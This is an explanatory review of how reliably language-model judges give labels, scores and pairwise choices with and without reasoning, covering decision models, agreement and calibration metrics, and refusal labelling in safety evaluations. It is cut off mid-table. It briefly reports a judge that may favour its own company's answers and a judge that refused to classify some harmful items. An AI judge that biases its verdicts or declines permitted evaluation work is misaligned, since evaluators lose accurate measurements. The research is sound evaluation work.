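# How reliably language models judge with and without reasoning when the output is a label, a score or a choice

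## What is a judge with a bounded output, and how is its reliability measured?

A language model judge is a language model that evaluates a text, usually one that another language model wrote. Developers use judges to score models on benchmarks, filter training data, pick the best of many candidate answers, and supply the reward when they train a new model. Human raters can do this too, but they are slow and expensive. Older automatic scores are fast but crude. BLEU counts the word sequences that a text shares with a reference text, but an open-ended answer often has no single reference to match.

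Most judges return a bounded output, meaning one from a short fixed list, such as a letter, a number, or a yes or no. The model can produce it at once (a direct verdict) or after written reasoning, which costs far more than the verdict itself. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) report in *JEV-as-a-Judge* that GPT-6, an OpenAI reasoning model, costs about $12 per 1,000 judgments even on its low reasoning setting. An evaluation team pays that again for every new model version it tests. Whether reasoning improves the verdicts depends on the task and on what counts as better.

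### A prompt and five kinds of task

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) uses a typical judge prompt. It tells the model that it is an expert evaluator and should prioritize correct facts, reasoning and final answer, then obedience to the user's explicit instructions, then helpfulness. It also tells the model not to reward length, formatting or a confident tone, and not to believe any claims about grading inside the responses. The user's request, response A and response B follow. The model must reply with only a small machine-readable record containing the winner and a probability that A is better. The permitted verdicts are "A" and "B", however long the responses are.

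This is a pairwise choice. Variants allow a tie, or offer four responses and ask for the best.

The other common tasks are pointwise, meaning the judge sees one response alone. In the simplest, the judge gives an exact label. Li and colleagues had judges compare the final answer of a reply with a trusted answer and return "correct", "incorrect" or "no answer". Safety evaluations rely on a special case, refusal labels, where the judge decides whether a model declined a request or complied with it. These labels can require a second judgment. One yes/no item in Subramanian's prompts asks whether the response refuses only if the request is genuinely harmful, so the judge has to decide both whether the response refused and whether the request was harmful.

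Whole-number ratings place the response on a scale. Subramanian used six levels, each with a description, from wrong or harmful up to fully correct and complete. When the judge had to rank sixteen responses to the same prompt, Subramanian used a 1–100 scale to limit ties. A rubric breaks the rating into written criteria, each with its own permitted verdicts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) used binary criteria ("met", "unmet", or "cannot assess") and ordinal criteria with several ordered levels. A rubric with ten criteria yields ten bounded verdicts on a single text, and the judge may give them one at a time or all together.

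### Bounded does not mean easy, or checkable

A judge with a bounded output may still have to do a lot of work to reach its answer. Suppose it gets two ten-page proofs of the same theorem, one of which has a false step on page seven, and must pick the valid one. The answer is a single letter, but finding it takes about as much work as refereeing both proofs.

Li and colleagues distinguish verdicts that a judge can read off the text from verdicts that it must derive. Their coding pairs illustrate the difference with a fixed output format, since every pair asks for one of the same two letters. They compared GPT-6 with Jev, a model that returns a verdict without writing any text. When the bug was visible in the code, both models picked the right program in 99–100% of pairs. When the judge had to trace what a program does, on problems from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, Jev scored 21.4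 points lower than GPT-6.

Whether a verdict is bounded is separate from whether it is verifiable. A verdict is verifiable if someone can check it against a known correct answer or an agreed human label. "What is the area of this rectangle?" has a verifiable answer but not a bounded one. The answer to "Is the area 50, yes or no?" is both bounded and verifiable. "Is this comment toxic, yes or no?" has a bounded answer, but for many comments nobody can verify it.

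Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call a rating task indeterminate when more than one rating is reasonable, either because the item or the criteria are ambiguous or because raters disagree on principle. For example, whether a comment is toxic can depend on the culture it comes from. If a form offers only "yes" and "no", a rater who finds both reasonable has to pick one, and the form doesn't record that the other was also reasonable. Raters can report this if they may mark every option they find reasonable, or if the form adds a "maybe" with instructions on when to use it. On an indeterminate task, a judge's "accuracy" against human labels only measures its agreement with whatever procedure reduced several reasonable ratings to one.

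### How a model delivers its verdict

The way to get a verdict from an ordinary language model that takes the least computation is to read its probabilities without generating any text. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A user can feed in the prompt, stop where the verdict would come, and read off the probabilities of "A" and "B". Suppose "A" has 0.60, "B" has 0.20, and the remaining 0.20 is spread over tokens that are not permitted verdicts. Dividing the first two by their sum, 0.80, gives 0.75 and 0.25. This verdict distribution gives more information than the most probable letter alone, and with ratings, a user can average over it instead of taking the most probable number. Subramanian queried the small open model Qwen3.5-4B-Base this way. Not every hosted service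 shows these probabilities.

The second way is to tell the model to write only the verdict, as the pairwise prompt above does. If the reply also includes a probability, that number is generated text and may not match the model's token probabilities. Replies can also break the format. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen3.6 27B returned a valid verdict on 4,998 of 5,172 items. The rest counted as errors, although many were service failures such as rate limits, so a low score can reflect technical failures as well as poor judgment.

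With chain of thought, the prompt asks the model to reason step by step and give its verdict last. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next, so the verdict can draw on intermediate results, such as a recomputed sum or the line where a proof goes wrong. Without the written reasoning, the model would have to compute these internally before answering. The reasoning has to come first because an explanation written after the verdict cannot change it.

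In a thinking mode, a model reasons at length before answering because it was trained to, rather than because the prompt asks it to. Users often see only a summary of this reasoning, and an effort setting controls how much the model does. Subramanian ran GPT-5.6 once with effort at "none" and once at "medium", which keeps the model fixed and changes only the reasoning. Such comparisons are the clearest evidence available on what reasoning adds, but many published comparisons don't isolate its effect as well. Li and colleagues told every judge to return a verdict and probabilities with no rationale, but ran most of their reasoning models at low effort, so those models could still have reasoned before giving a short reply. Leaving the effort unset doesn't avoid the problem, because the vendor's default then applies. In Rao and Callison-Burch's main runs, the default was medium for GPT-5.6 Luna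 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and an undocumented level for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which they reached through the reseller OpenRouter.

Decision models do not generate text. TypeSafe released the first model described this way, Jev, in September 2026. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), by the company's founder, describes it as a model that attaches probabilities to every answer and whose possible outputs the user defines in advance. TypeSafe calls the class "System One", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, automatic judgment. The programmer Simon Willison preferred "decision model" in an early independent account, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (Willison, 2026), and researchers have adopted that name.

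A user sends Jev a text or record plus any number of questions, which it evaluates in parallel. There are three types:

- A Noul (short for Bernoulli) puts forward a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Rao and Callison-Burch read anything above 0.5 as a yes.
- A Choice returns a probability for each option on a list, and the most probable option is the verdict.
- A Score takes a series of described levels and returns a position on that scale, which Rao and Callison-Burch rounded to the nearest level.

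Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output. Almeida also writes that it "can't hallucinate", which is true only in the sense that its answer always comes from the list. Willison complains that when Jev picks the wrong answer, which it still can, the user gets a number and no indication of what in the text produced it.

Other developers followed within weeks. Perplexity's Decider is a fine-tuned version of the open model Qwen3.8-27B. By late October, Subramanian had tested fourteen decision models, including Kev-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. These models share an interface but differ in size, training recipe and accuracy, so a result for Jev may not hold for other decision models.

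### The measures

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match the correct answer or the human label. For ratings, the strict version, exact accuracy, counts only exact matches. Accuracy is easy to misread because it depends on how unevenly the labels are distributed. On HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot replies with human ratings, Rao and Callison-Burch found that a rule that ignores the text and always gives the same rating reached 60.0% exact accuracy. Jev and the three language models they tested alongside it all scored lower.

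*Kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if each rater handed out labels at random in their usual proportions. Take 100 invented responses that a human and a judge have both labelled as refusals or not:

| | Human: refused | Human: complied |
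|---|---|---|
| Judge: refused | 12 | 8 |
| Judge: complied | 8 | 72 |

They agree on 12 + 72 = 84 responses, so $p_o = 0.84$. Each labels 20% of the responses "refused" and 80% "complied", so by chance they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 of the responses. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, which means their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect. A judge that answered "complied" every time would have an accuracy of 80% and a kappa of zero.

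Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, which makes little sense on a scale. *Weighted kappa* charges more for bigger misses:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} w_{ij}\, E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(k-1)^2}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of items that the judge puts at level $i$ and the human at level $j$, $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $k$ is the number of levels. Rao and Callison-Burch report the "quadratic" version, which uses these squared weights. If the human gives a 5 on a five-level scale, a 4 from the judge is penalized one-sixteenth as much as a 1.

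*Rank correlation* asks only whether the judge puts responses in the same order as the humans. Spearman's version, written ρ, replaces each score by its rank and computes the ordinary correlation of the ranks, with tied items sharing their average rank. If there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. If humans rank four responses 1, 2, 3, 4 and the judge ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 0.8. A judge that always scores exactly one level below the humans has a perfect rank correlation and an exact accuracy of zero. Which figure matters depends on the use: picking the best of sixteen answers needs only the order, while a pass mark needs the level.

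*Calibration error* concerns the judge's probabilities. Sort the verdicts into bins by confidence (Li and colleagues use ten bins, and take the probability of the chosen verdict as the confidence), then compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\,\bigr|$$

Suppose 60 of 100 verdicts have an average confidence of 0.95 and 51 of them (85%) are right, while the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.65 and 26 of them (65%) are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that confidence helps find a judge's mistakes. A judge that reports 0.8 on everything and is right 80% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. To measure how well confidence separates the two, Li and colleagues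 use the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen error has lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct verdict. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

*Flip rate* is how often a pairwise judge prefers a different response when it sees the same pair in the opposite order. A consistent judge changes its letter because its preferred response has moved. A judge that always answered "A" would flip on every pair and still score 50% accuracy over both orders. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of pairs in which one response is objectively correct, Subramanian measured a flip rate of 38.6% for Kev-4B and 9.7% for GPT-5.6 without reasoning. The usual remedy is to run both orders and average the probabilities.

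For any of these numbers, a finding of "no significant difference" between two judges can mean that they are equally good or that the sample is too small to tell. To separate these cases, Rao and Callison-Burch claim parity only if the 90% interval for the accuracy difference lies within five points of zero. They call a comparison inconclusive if it neither meets that standard nor shows a clear gap. Of Jev's 27 comparisons with language model judges, 8 showed a clear gap, 8 reached parity and 11 were inconclusive.

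### When "off" is not off

Comparing a judge with and without reasoning requires switching the reasoning off, which vendors do not always allow. According to Google's developer documentation page *Thinking*, users cannot turn thinking off for Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the "minimal" level on other Gemini 3 models only brings it as close to zero as possible. The settings table in Google's *Gemini thinking* lists only low, medium and high for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash allows a thinking budget of zero, but Google warns that reasoning-style text may still appear in the ordinary output.

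In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (October 2026) measured how common that last problem is. They tested six models (three sizes of Qwen3, plus DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash) on six benchmarks, two with yes/no answers, two with multiple choice and two with open-ended mathematics. Each model answered under several conditions, including thinking on, thinking off, and thinking off plus a strict instruction to give the final answer without any reasoning. Gemini-3-Flash has no true off setting, so they used "minimal" instead.

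The researchers then split every response into the final answer and whatever text came before it. A second model, GPT-5.5, read the question and that text, with no information on which model or condition had produced it, and decided whether it contained an actual inferential step such as a computation, a comparison or an elimination. A lead-in like "The answer is" did not count, and neither did restating the question. The share of responses with at least one such step is the explicit inference rate:

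| Type of question | Thinking off | Thinking off, strict instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 5.15% | 0.12% |
| Multiple choice | 45.57% | 5.39% |
| Open-ended | 99.69% | 62.00% |

So on open-ended questions, the switch did almost nothing to stop visible reasoning, because the models moved it into the answer. The measurement looks sound. Five human annotators labelled a sample of 600 responses and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 98.8% of them on average, and Claude Opus 4.8, a judge from another company, gave similar rates on the full set. However, the averages are weighted towards small models, because Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B ran on the complete benchmarks and the other four ran on samples, so those two supplied about three quarters of the responses.

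Suppressing the reasoning lowered accuracy only slightly on yes/no and multiple-choice questions. On open-ended ones, the strict instruction lowered accuracy by about 15 points on average across the five models whose thinking can be fully disabled. Lei and colleagues also tested a harsher method on four of the models. They began the response with "The answer is" and an open answer box, and scored only what the model put in that first box. Compared with only turning thinking off, this lowered accuracy by 9 points on yes/no questions, 18 on multiple-choice questions and 51 on open-ended ones. Part of the drop is a formatting problem, because about 7% of the yes/no responses and 12% of the multiple-choice ones had a first box that was empty, unclosed or unreadable, and these counted as wrong. Nearly all of them came from DeepSeek. Formatting could explain much of the loss on yes/no and multiple-choice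 questions, but it cannot explain the 51-point loss on open-ended ones.

Yes/no questions may just be easier than mathematics problems, so the researchers also tested the same questions in different formats. They gave Qwen3-32B, with thinking off, multiple-choice questions with numerical answers, and 87% of its responses contained explicit inference. When each question was rewritten to propose an answer and ask whether it was correct, the rate fell to 37%, while accuracy barely changed (77.8% before, 78.9% after). Format therefore matters by itself, but 37% is still well above the 5% average for yes/no questions. Subject matters too. On four-option questions from the benchmark MMLU, 4% of the same model's humanities answers contained explicit inference, compared with 60% of its science and mathematics answers. A bounded answer makes it easier for a model to skip the working, but less so when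 the question requires a calculation.

None of these benchmarks involves judging another model's text, so the rates do not apply directly to judges. The closest task to an "A or B" verdict is probably the multiple-choice question, where turning thinking off left visible reasoning in nearly half of the responses and a strict instruction removed most of it. An experimenter who wants a verdict without reasoning should turn thinking off, also give that instruction, and check the responses for reasoning. Even if they contain none, the provider may still run and bill for hidden reasoning, so the token counts on the bill are worth checking.

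## Can a model assign exact labels without reasoning?

Models assign exact labels when they sort a text into a class, such as "sports" for a news story or "sarcastic" for a tweet, or when they decide whether a response gives the same answer as a trusted one. On both tasks, capable models usually score within two or three points of their reasoned results when they skip the reasoning, and they often score higher on mathematical answers. Reasoning is worth using mainly for irony and sarcasm, and with very small models.

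### Sorting a text into a class

Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, compared seven ways of prompting nine models on five public datasets. The direct prompt asks for one label from a list. The other six make the model write something before it answers:

- Chain of thought adds the line "Let's think step by step".
- Self-consistency samples several chains of thought and takes the majority label.
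- Long chain of thought allows up to 2,048 tokens per call, where the other methods get 512.
- Tree of thoughts has the model write several possible next steps, score them and continue from the best.
- Graph of thoughts does the same but lets the branches merge.
- Bagging of cues collects separate clues, each with its own tentative label, and combines the labels.

The models saw no worked examples, and the researchers ran every combination five times. Their main score is macro-F1. For each class, F1 combines precision $P$ (how many of the texts that got the label deserve it) and recall $R$ (how many of the texts that deserve the label got it):

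$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro-F1 is the plain average over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. These are the averages for the five large models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2:

| Task | Direct | Chain of thought | Self-consistency | Long chain of thought | Tree of thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic (4 classes) | 85.5 | 86.3 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 78.9 |
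| Question type (6 classes) | 87.7 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 87.8 | 77.9 |
| Sentiment (2 classes) | 94.6 | 94.4 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 90.2 |
| Irony (2 classes) | 77.5 | 77.0 | 77.7 | 79.8 | 76.9 |
| Sarcasm (2 classes) | 62.8 | 64.1 | 65.2 | 67.9 | 65.4 |

Over all five tasks, chain of thought adds half a point, self-consistency adds one point and long chain of thought adds just under two, while tree of thoughts loses almost four. Guo and colleagues report a slightly higher typical gain of 1% to 3% from the two simplest methods on large models. Many of the reasoning methods used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as the direct prompt.

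Guo and colleagues call topic and question type "objective" tasks and the other three "subjective", and conclude that reasoning helps more on subjective ones. The sentiment scores don't fit that description, since no method raised them by more than 0.3 points. In irony and sarcasm, the literal words often suggest the wrong label. A model has to detect a mismatch between what the tweet says and what its writer meant, and writing down both may help. But the gain depends on the model. Long chain of thought raised the sarcasm score of Kimi-K2 from 56.4 to 68.9 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 53.7 to 64.0, while the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Max each fell by a little under a point.

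Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking mode was probably on under the direct prompt, which may explain its results. The paper reports each method's score per token, and those figures imply that Gemini used about 29 times as many tokens as Kimi-K2 under that prompt on the same news stories, far more than a one-word label requires. If so, its "direct" scores already include reasoning, and the table somewhat understates what reasoning adds.

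Reasoning had inconsistent effects on the four small models. Chain of thought raised Qwen3-8B's sarcasm score from 32.0 to 53.0 but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 62.1 to 52.2. Tree of thoughts lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on news topics from 82.8 to 48.0. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's sarcasm labels were right 32% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. It was probably overusing one label, and a stricter threshold for that label might have fixed much of the problem without reasoning.

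A threshold has to be applied to a score, and the model's token probabilities can be used as one. Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026) tested this on a harder sorting task in *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*. They gave four older open models (7 to 70 billion parameters) the abstracts of medical papers and asked whether each paper belonged in a systematic review of a particular class of drugs. Across the 15 reviews, experts had accepted between 2% and 35% of the abstracts.

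Both methods did poorly on plain yes/no labels, though chain of thought had a small edge. Its average Matthews correlation (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.188, against 0.171 for direct verdicts. But direct token probabilities were better at ranking the abstracts. Their area under the precision-recall curve was 0.363, compared with 0.252 for chain of thought and about 0.19 for a random ranking.

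That comparison favours the probabilities, because a chain of thought that ends in a bare "yes" leaves all the accepted abstracts tied, and Proboszcz and Cichosz did not read the probabilities after the reasoning. But the direct method is far cheaper to run, and someone screening thousands of papers needs a ranking more than yes/no labels. Adding the three most similar labelled abstracts to the prompt raised the direct method's ranking score to 0.476 but did not improve the yes/no labels. Conventional classifiers trained on the labelled abstracts reached 0.50 to 0.55, so a team that already has plenty of labels may not need a language model for this job.

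### Matching a response to a known answer

A judge that is given the correct answer only has to find the final answer in the response and check whether the two are equivalent, as "3/4" and "0.75" are. This can be easy even when the problem is very hard to solve.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models as judges on 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult questions on many subjects. Each model saw the question, Gemini 3.1 Pro's response and the correct answer, and returned "true" or "false". Each judged with three prompts of increasing detail and at two levels of reasoning effort, low and medium (the default), for a total of 60 judge designs. The study varied effort only on this task, not in its sentiment and toxicity ratings.

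| Items | Number | Accuracy, default effort | Accuracy, low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 600 | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| All 60 designs agreed | 429 | 100% | 100% |
| At least 90% agreed | 124 | 96.8% | 96.1% |
| Fewer than 90% agreed | 47 | 64.2% | 64.5% |

Lowering the reasoning effort made almost no difference, even on the 47 ambiguous items. But all ten models could still reason at low effort, so the experiment doesn't show how they would do with no reasoning.

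The other limit is that the judges set most of the labels they were scored against. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took a verdict as correct if at least 90% of the designs gave it, which decided 553 of the 600 items, and they settled the other 47 by hand. A mistake shared by that many designs therefore counted as correct, so the 96.5% is too high by some unknown amount, and the 100% in the table is true by definition.

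This affects the comparison between effort levels less than it affects the accuracy figure. On 429 items, every model gave the same verdict at both levels, whatever the right label was. Over the full set, changing only the effort flipped 2.0% of verdicts, though some of those flips may be run-to-run variation. Changing only the model flipped 4.1%. On the ambiguous items, the figures were 13.5% for effort and 36.5% for the model, so the choice of model mattered much more than the reasoning effort.

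### Equal accuracy, different errors

A matching judge can err by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are wrong acceptances. Accuracy counts both kinds of error together, so it can't show which kind a judge makes.

Three of the judges had nearly the same accuracy over 3,600 verdicts each. The last column below shows wrong acceptances minus wrong rejections as a share of all verdicts, which is how much the judge would raise or lower the score of the model under test.

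| Judge | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Shift in the tested model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.3% | 105 | 28 | +2.1 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.3% | 78 | 55 | +0.6 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.4% | 57 | 72 | −0.4 points |

If one paper used Claude Sonnet 5 and another used DeepSeek V4 Pro to grade the same responses, their scores would differ by 2.5 points, yet both could truthfully report that their judge was 96% accurate. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the extreme case, was 94.1% accurate, but about 97% of its errors were wrong acceptances, which would add 5.6 points to the score. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that Gemini may favor answers from a model made by the same company.

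Reasoning effort hardly affected leniency on average (69.2% at the default level, 66.9% at low), but leniency changed a lot for at least one model. For Qwen 3.8 27B, it fell from 77.6% at default effort to 50.0% at low effort. Accuracy barely moved, from 97.3% to 96.9%, so it would not have revealed the change in leniency.

The prompt had a stronger and more regular effect. Leniency fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest, while accuracy again barely moved (96.6% and 96.0%). Leniency fell partly because, under the long prompt, the judge must check the reasoning in the response as well as the final answer, and fail the whole response for one critical error. A response that reaches the right answer by a bad argument therefore passes under the short prompt but should fail under the long one. Such instructions are better left out when the goal is only to check whether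 the final answers match.

### Ten tokens against 8,192

The best evidence on judging with the reasoning truly removed comes from much smaller models. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) had two "student" models answer 32,412 questions from eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Sixteen open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters then judged the answers, with the correct answer in the prompt. The judges had to reply with one word when limited to 10 tokens, but explained their reasoning first when allowed 8,192, using a thinking mode if they had one. Three of the sixteen always think and can't finish in 10 tokens, which leaves thirteen to compare.

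The best result in the whole set came from a ten-token judge: Microsoft's Phi-4, with an accuracy of 89.55%. The averages for mathematics and general reasoning (three benchmarks each) show how much the effect of reasoning varied:

| Judge | Parameters | Mathematics, 10 tokens | Mathematics, 8,192 tokens | General, 10 tokens | General, 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 14B | 95.9% | 93.3% | 86.5% | 85.8% |
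| Qwen3-14B | 14B | 96.4% | 93.8% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 94.1% | 92.0% | 83.4% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 95.9% | 94.4% | 58.7% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 96.6% | 94.1% | 74.8% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6B | 75.6% | 86.7% | 62.6% | 70.7% |

On mathematics, the ten-token verdict was better for 8 of the 13 judges, while on general reasoning the long verdict was better for 8 of 13. Laddha and colleagues conclude that whether reasoning helps depends on the type of task and not on the model's capability. Their mathematics results suggest that capability matters too, because the ten-token verdict was better for all seven judges above 3 billion parameters and worse for all four below that size. The two judges with exactly 3 billion had opposite results.

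Reasoning may hurt a judge even when it already has the answer. Laddha and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on one set of altered arithmetic problems fell from 96.0% to 85.5% with the long budget. The new errors were concentrated on responses with partly correct working and a wrong final answer. The judge accepted the student's steps as plausible and failed to make the required comparison. The two conditions also differed in prompt wording and, for the Qwen3 models, in sampling settings, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

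The general-reasoning results are harder to interpret. On WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, the long budget raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%. Laddha and colleagues say this is because pronouns take step-by-step work to resolve. But the judge was given the correct answer, so it didn't need to resolve the pronoun. The long budget may instead have helped it work out which option a rambling response finally chose.

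The labels here are also suspect. A program produced them by extracting the student's final answer and comparing it with the correct one. On HellaSwag, where the student picks the best ending for a passage, six of the strongest judges all scored between 79.2% and 79.7% with the long budget. Models that differ this much in size and training are unlikely to fail at the same rate on such a simple comparison, so the program probably got a fair share of the labels wrong. If so, the scores on general reasoning are too low, and small differences between the strong judges mean little.

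A model that is good at matching isn't necessarily good at scoring open-ended answers. When the same judges rated conversations from the benchmark MT-Bench on a five-point scale, Phi-4 dropped to ninth place, with a rank correlation of 0.21. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason, came first with 0.57. However, the target scores came from two larger language models, and the test used only 80 conversations. On news summaries that humans had rated, plain Phi-4 was slightly ahead again (0.52 against 0.48).

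### What a JSON format does

Developers often have a judge return its label in JSON, a text format that other programs can read. Vaugrante and Hagendorff required all their judges to reply with a JSON record containing one field, "correct", set to true or false.

The worry that structured formats make models worse goes back to Tam, Wu and colleagues' *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024). As Vaugrante and Hagendorff summarize it, these formats tended to lower performance on open-ended reasoning tasks, while classification stayed the same or improved. The likely cause is that a format leaves the model no room to reason before answering if it has only an answer field, or if the explanation field comes after the answer. This doesn't hurt classification tasks that need no reasoning.

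More recent results fit this account. Proboszcz and Cichosz compared one-word answers with JSON answers on their 15 medical tasks and found almost no difference in average ranking quality (0.228 for the single word and 0.236 for JSON). JSON did slightly better on eleven tasks and worse on one. They did not test JSON on reasoning problems. The closest recent evidence on those comes from Lei and colleagues, who forced models to begin with the answer. This reduced accuracy far more on open-ended questions than on yes/no ones. Their format was an answer box, not JSON, but it also removed the space to work before answering.

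A thinking model should be less exposed to this problem, because it reasons before it starts the record. For a model without a thinking mode, the fix is to ask for the reasoning before the record, or to put the reasoning field before the verdict field. JSON can be convenient for getting a direct verdict. Proboszcz and Cichosz began the model's reply with the record already filled in up to the verdict, so that the next token had to be the verdict and they could read its probabilities. Rankings based on these probabilities scored 0.346, close to the 0.362 from the probabilities of a plain "yes" or "no".

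## Can a model recognise refusals and harmful answers without reasoning?

In safety evaluations, a judge often has to label how a model responded to a request it perhaps should have refused. A capable judge can usually tell without reasoning whether the model refused. It is harder to tell whether the response gave real help and whether that help was harmful. Reasoning has helped little on these questions so far, and on one benchmark a written policy helped about three times as much as reasoning did.

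### Declining, helping and doing harm

Evaluations often run three questions together: did the model decline, did it help, and was the help harmful? Suppose a user asks for a fake doctor's note to get out of work. These are four possible replies:

| Reply | Does it say no? | Does it help? |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | Yes | No |
| "I can't write a fake note. The usual wording, though, is as follows…" | Yes | Yes |
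| "Many employers will give you a personal day if you ask." | No | Not with the note |
| "Of course! A doctor's note is a short letter that a doctor signs." | No | Barely |

A judge can mostly fill in the middle column from the wording. For the last column, it has to compare what the user wanted with what the reply delivers. Harm can also depend on facts outside the text. A convincing fake note does no harm as a prop in a school play. "Yes, that mushroom is safe to eat" contains no alarming words, but it could kill someone if it is wrong.

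Recognising a refusal takes more than searching for set phrases. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for an advertisement urging children to eat laundry detergent. The model instead warned parents to keep detergent away from their children. The response contained no refusal phrase, so a program that looks for one at the start of a response counted it as compliance. Of 1,361 human-labelled responses from the StrongREJECT benchmark, 1,070 had not complied, and the program counted 716 of those as compliance.

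### Direct verdicts against human labels

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a different team from the one that tested Jev, needed a judge to label 3,200 responses to harmful requests. They tried two candidates on 100 request–response pairs that two of the authors had already labelled. The labels come in three layers. The first is the action: full compliance, partial compliance or non-compliance. Here the judge must go by what the response delivers, so a reply that announces a refusal and then does the task counts as compliance. The second layer is the reason the model gave for not complying, if any, and the third is a list of features such as an apology or an offer of other help. This is each candidate's kappa against the human labels:

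| Layer | GPT-5.3, high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.886 | 0.857 |
| Reason for not complying | 0.777 | 0.859 |
| Features (average of 12) | 0.63 | 0.76 |

On the action, GPT-5.5 matched the human label for 95 responses in 100, and the difference between the two models was about one response in 100. GPT-5.5 did better on the other two layers, but it is the newer model, so its lead may have nothing to do with reasoning. The comparison shows that a direct verdict can get close to human labels on this task.

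The conditions were favourable, because the prompt contained about 6,000 tokens of rules and 25 worked examples, and the two human coders had agreed on every action label, so there were few borderline cases. GPT-5.5 did less well at deciding whether a refusal came with substantial help of another kind, matching the human label 83% of the time. It also refused to classify about 0.5% of the items in the full set because of their content. An evaluation team should count these items separately, since they are likely to be among the most harmful.

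Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026), in *SpeechJBB*, validated a GPT-4.1 judge with three labels: refusal, deflection (the reply neither refuses nor addresses the harmful request) and compliance. The judge gave its label first and a short reason afterwards, so these were direct verdicts. Two people labelled 180 responses, which gives 360 comparisons with the judge:

| | Human: refusal | Human: deflection | Human: compliance |
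|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: refusal | 106 | 12 | 2 |
| Judge: deflection | 1 | 103 | 16 |
| Judge: compliance | 0 | 23 | 97 |

The judge agreed with the humans in 306 of 360 comparisons (85%), with an average kappa of 0.775. The humans agreed with each other on 86.7% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.80. Of the 54 disagreements between the judge and the humans, 52 involved deflection and only two were between refusal and compliance.

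In the same counts, judging whether a reply complied is harder than judging whether it refused. The judge and the humans agree on refusal in 345 comparisons (96%) and on compliance in 319 (89%). The humans had the same trouble, since 21 of their 24 disagreements with each other were between deflection and compliance. The judge's instructions count an on-topic reply as compliance if it "provides value toward the harmful goal", but they don't set a minimum, so more reasoning can't settle how much value is enough.

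Ceccatelli and colleagues sampled equal numbers of responses from each of the judge's three labels. This lets them measure how often each label is right, but the 85% would change on data with a different mix of labels. They also did not compare the judge with one that reasons.

### Small judges and rare compliance

Smaller models can do much worse. Davis and colleagues asked three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters whether a response complied with a request, and told them to answer only "yes" or "no". They compared the answers with human labels on two benchmarks, StrongREJECT, where 21% of the responses had complied, and HarmBench, where 45% had.

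They report F1 for the compliant responses and mean error, which is the average distance between the verdict, counted as 0 or 1, and the human score.

| Judge | StrongREJECT: compliant responses found (of 291) | StrongREJECT: false alarms (of 1,070) | StrongREJECT: mean error | StrongREJECT: F1 | HarmBench: mean error | HarmBench: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 10 | 7 | 0.191 | 0.07 | 0.439 | 0.03 |
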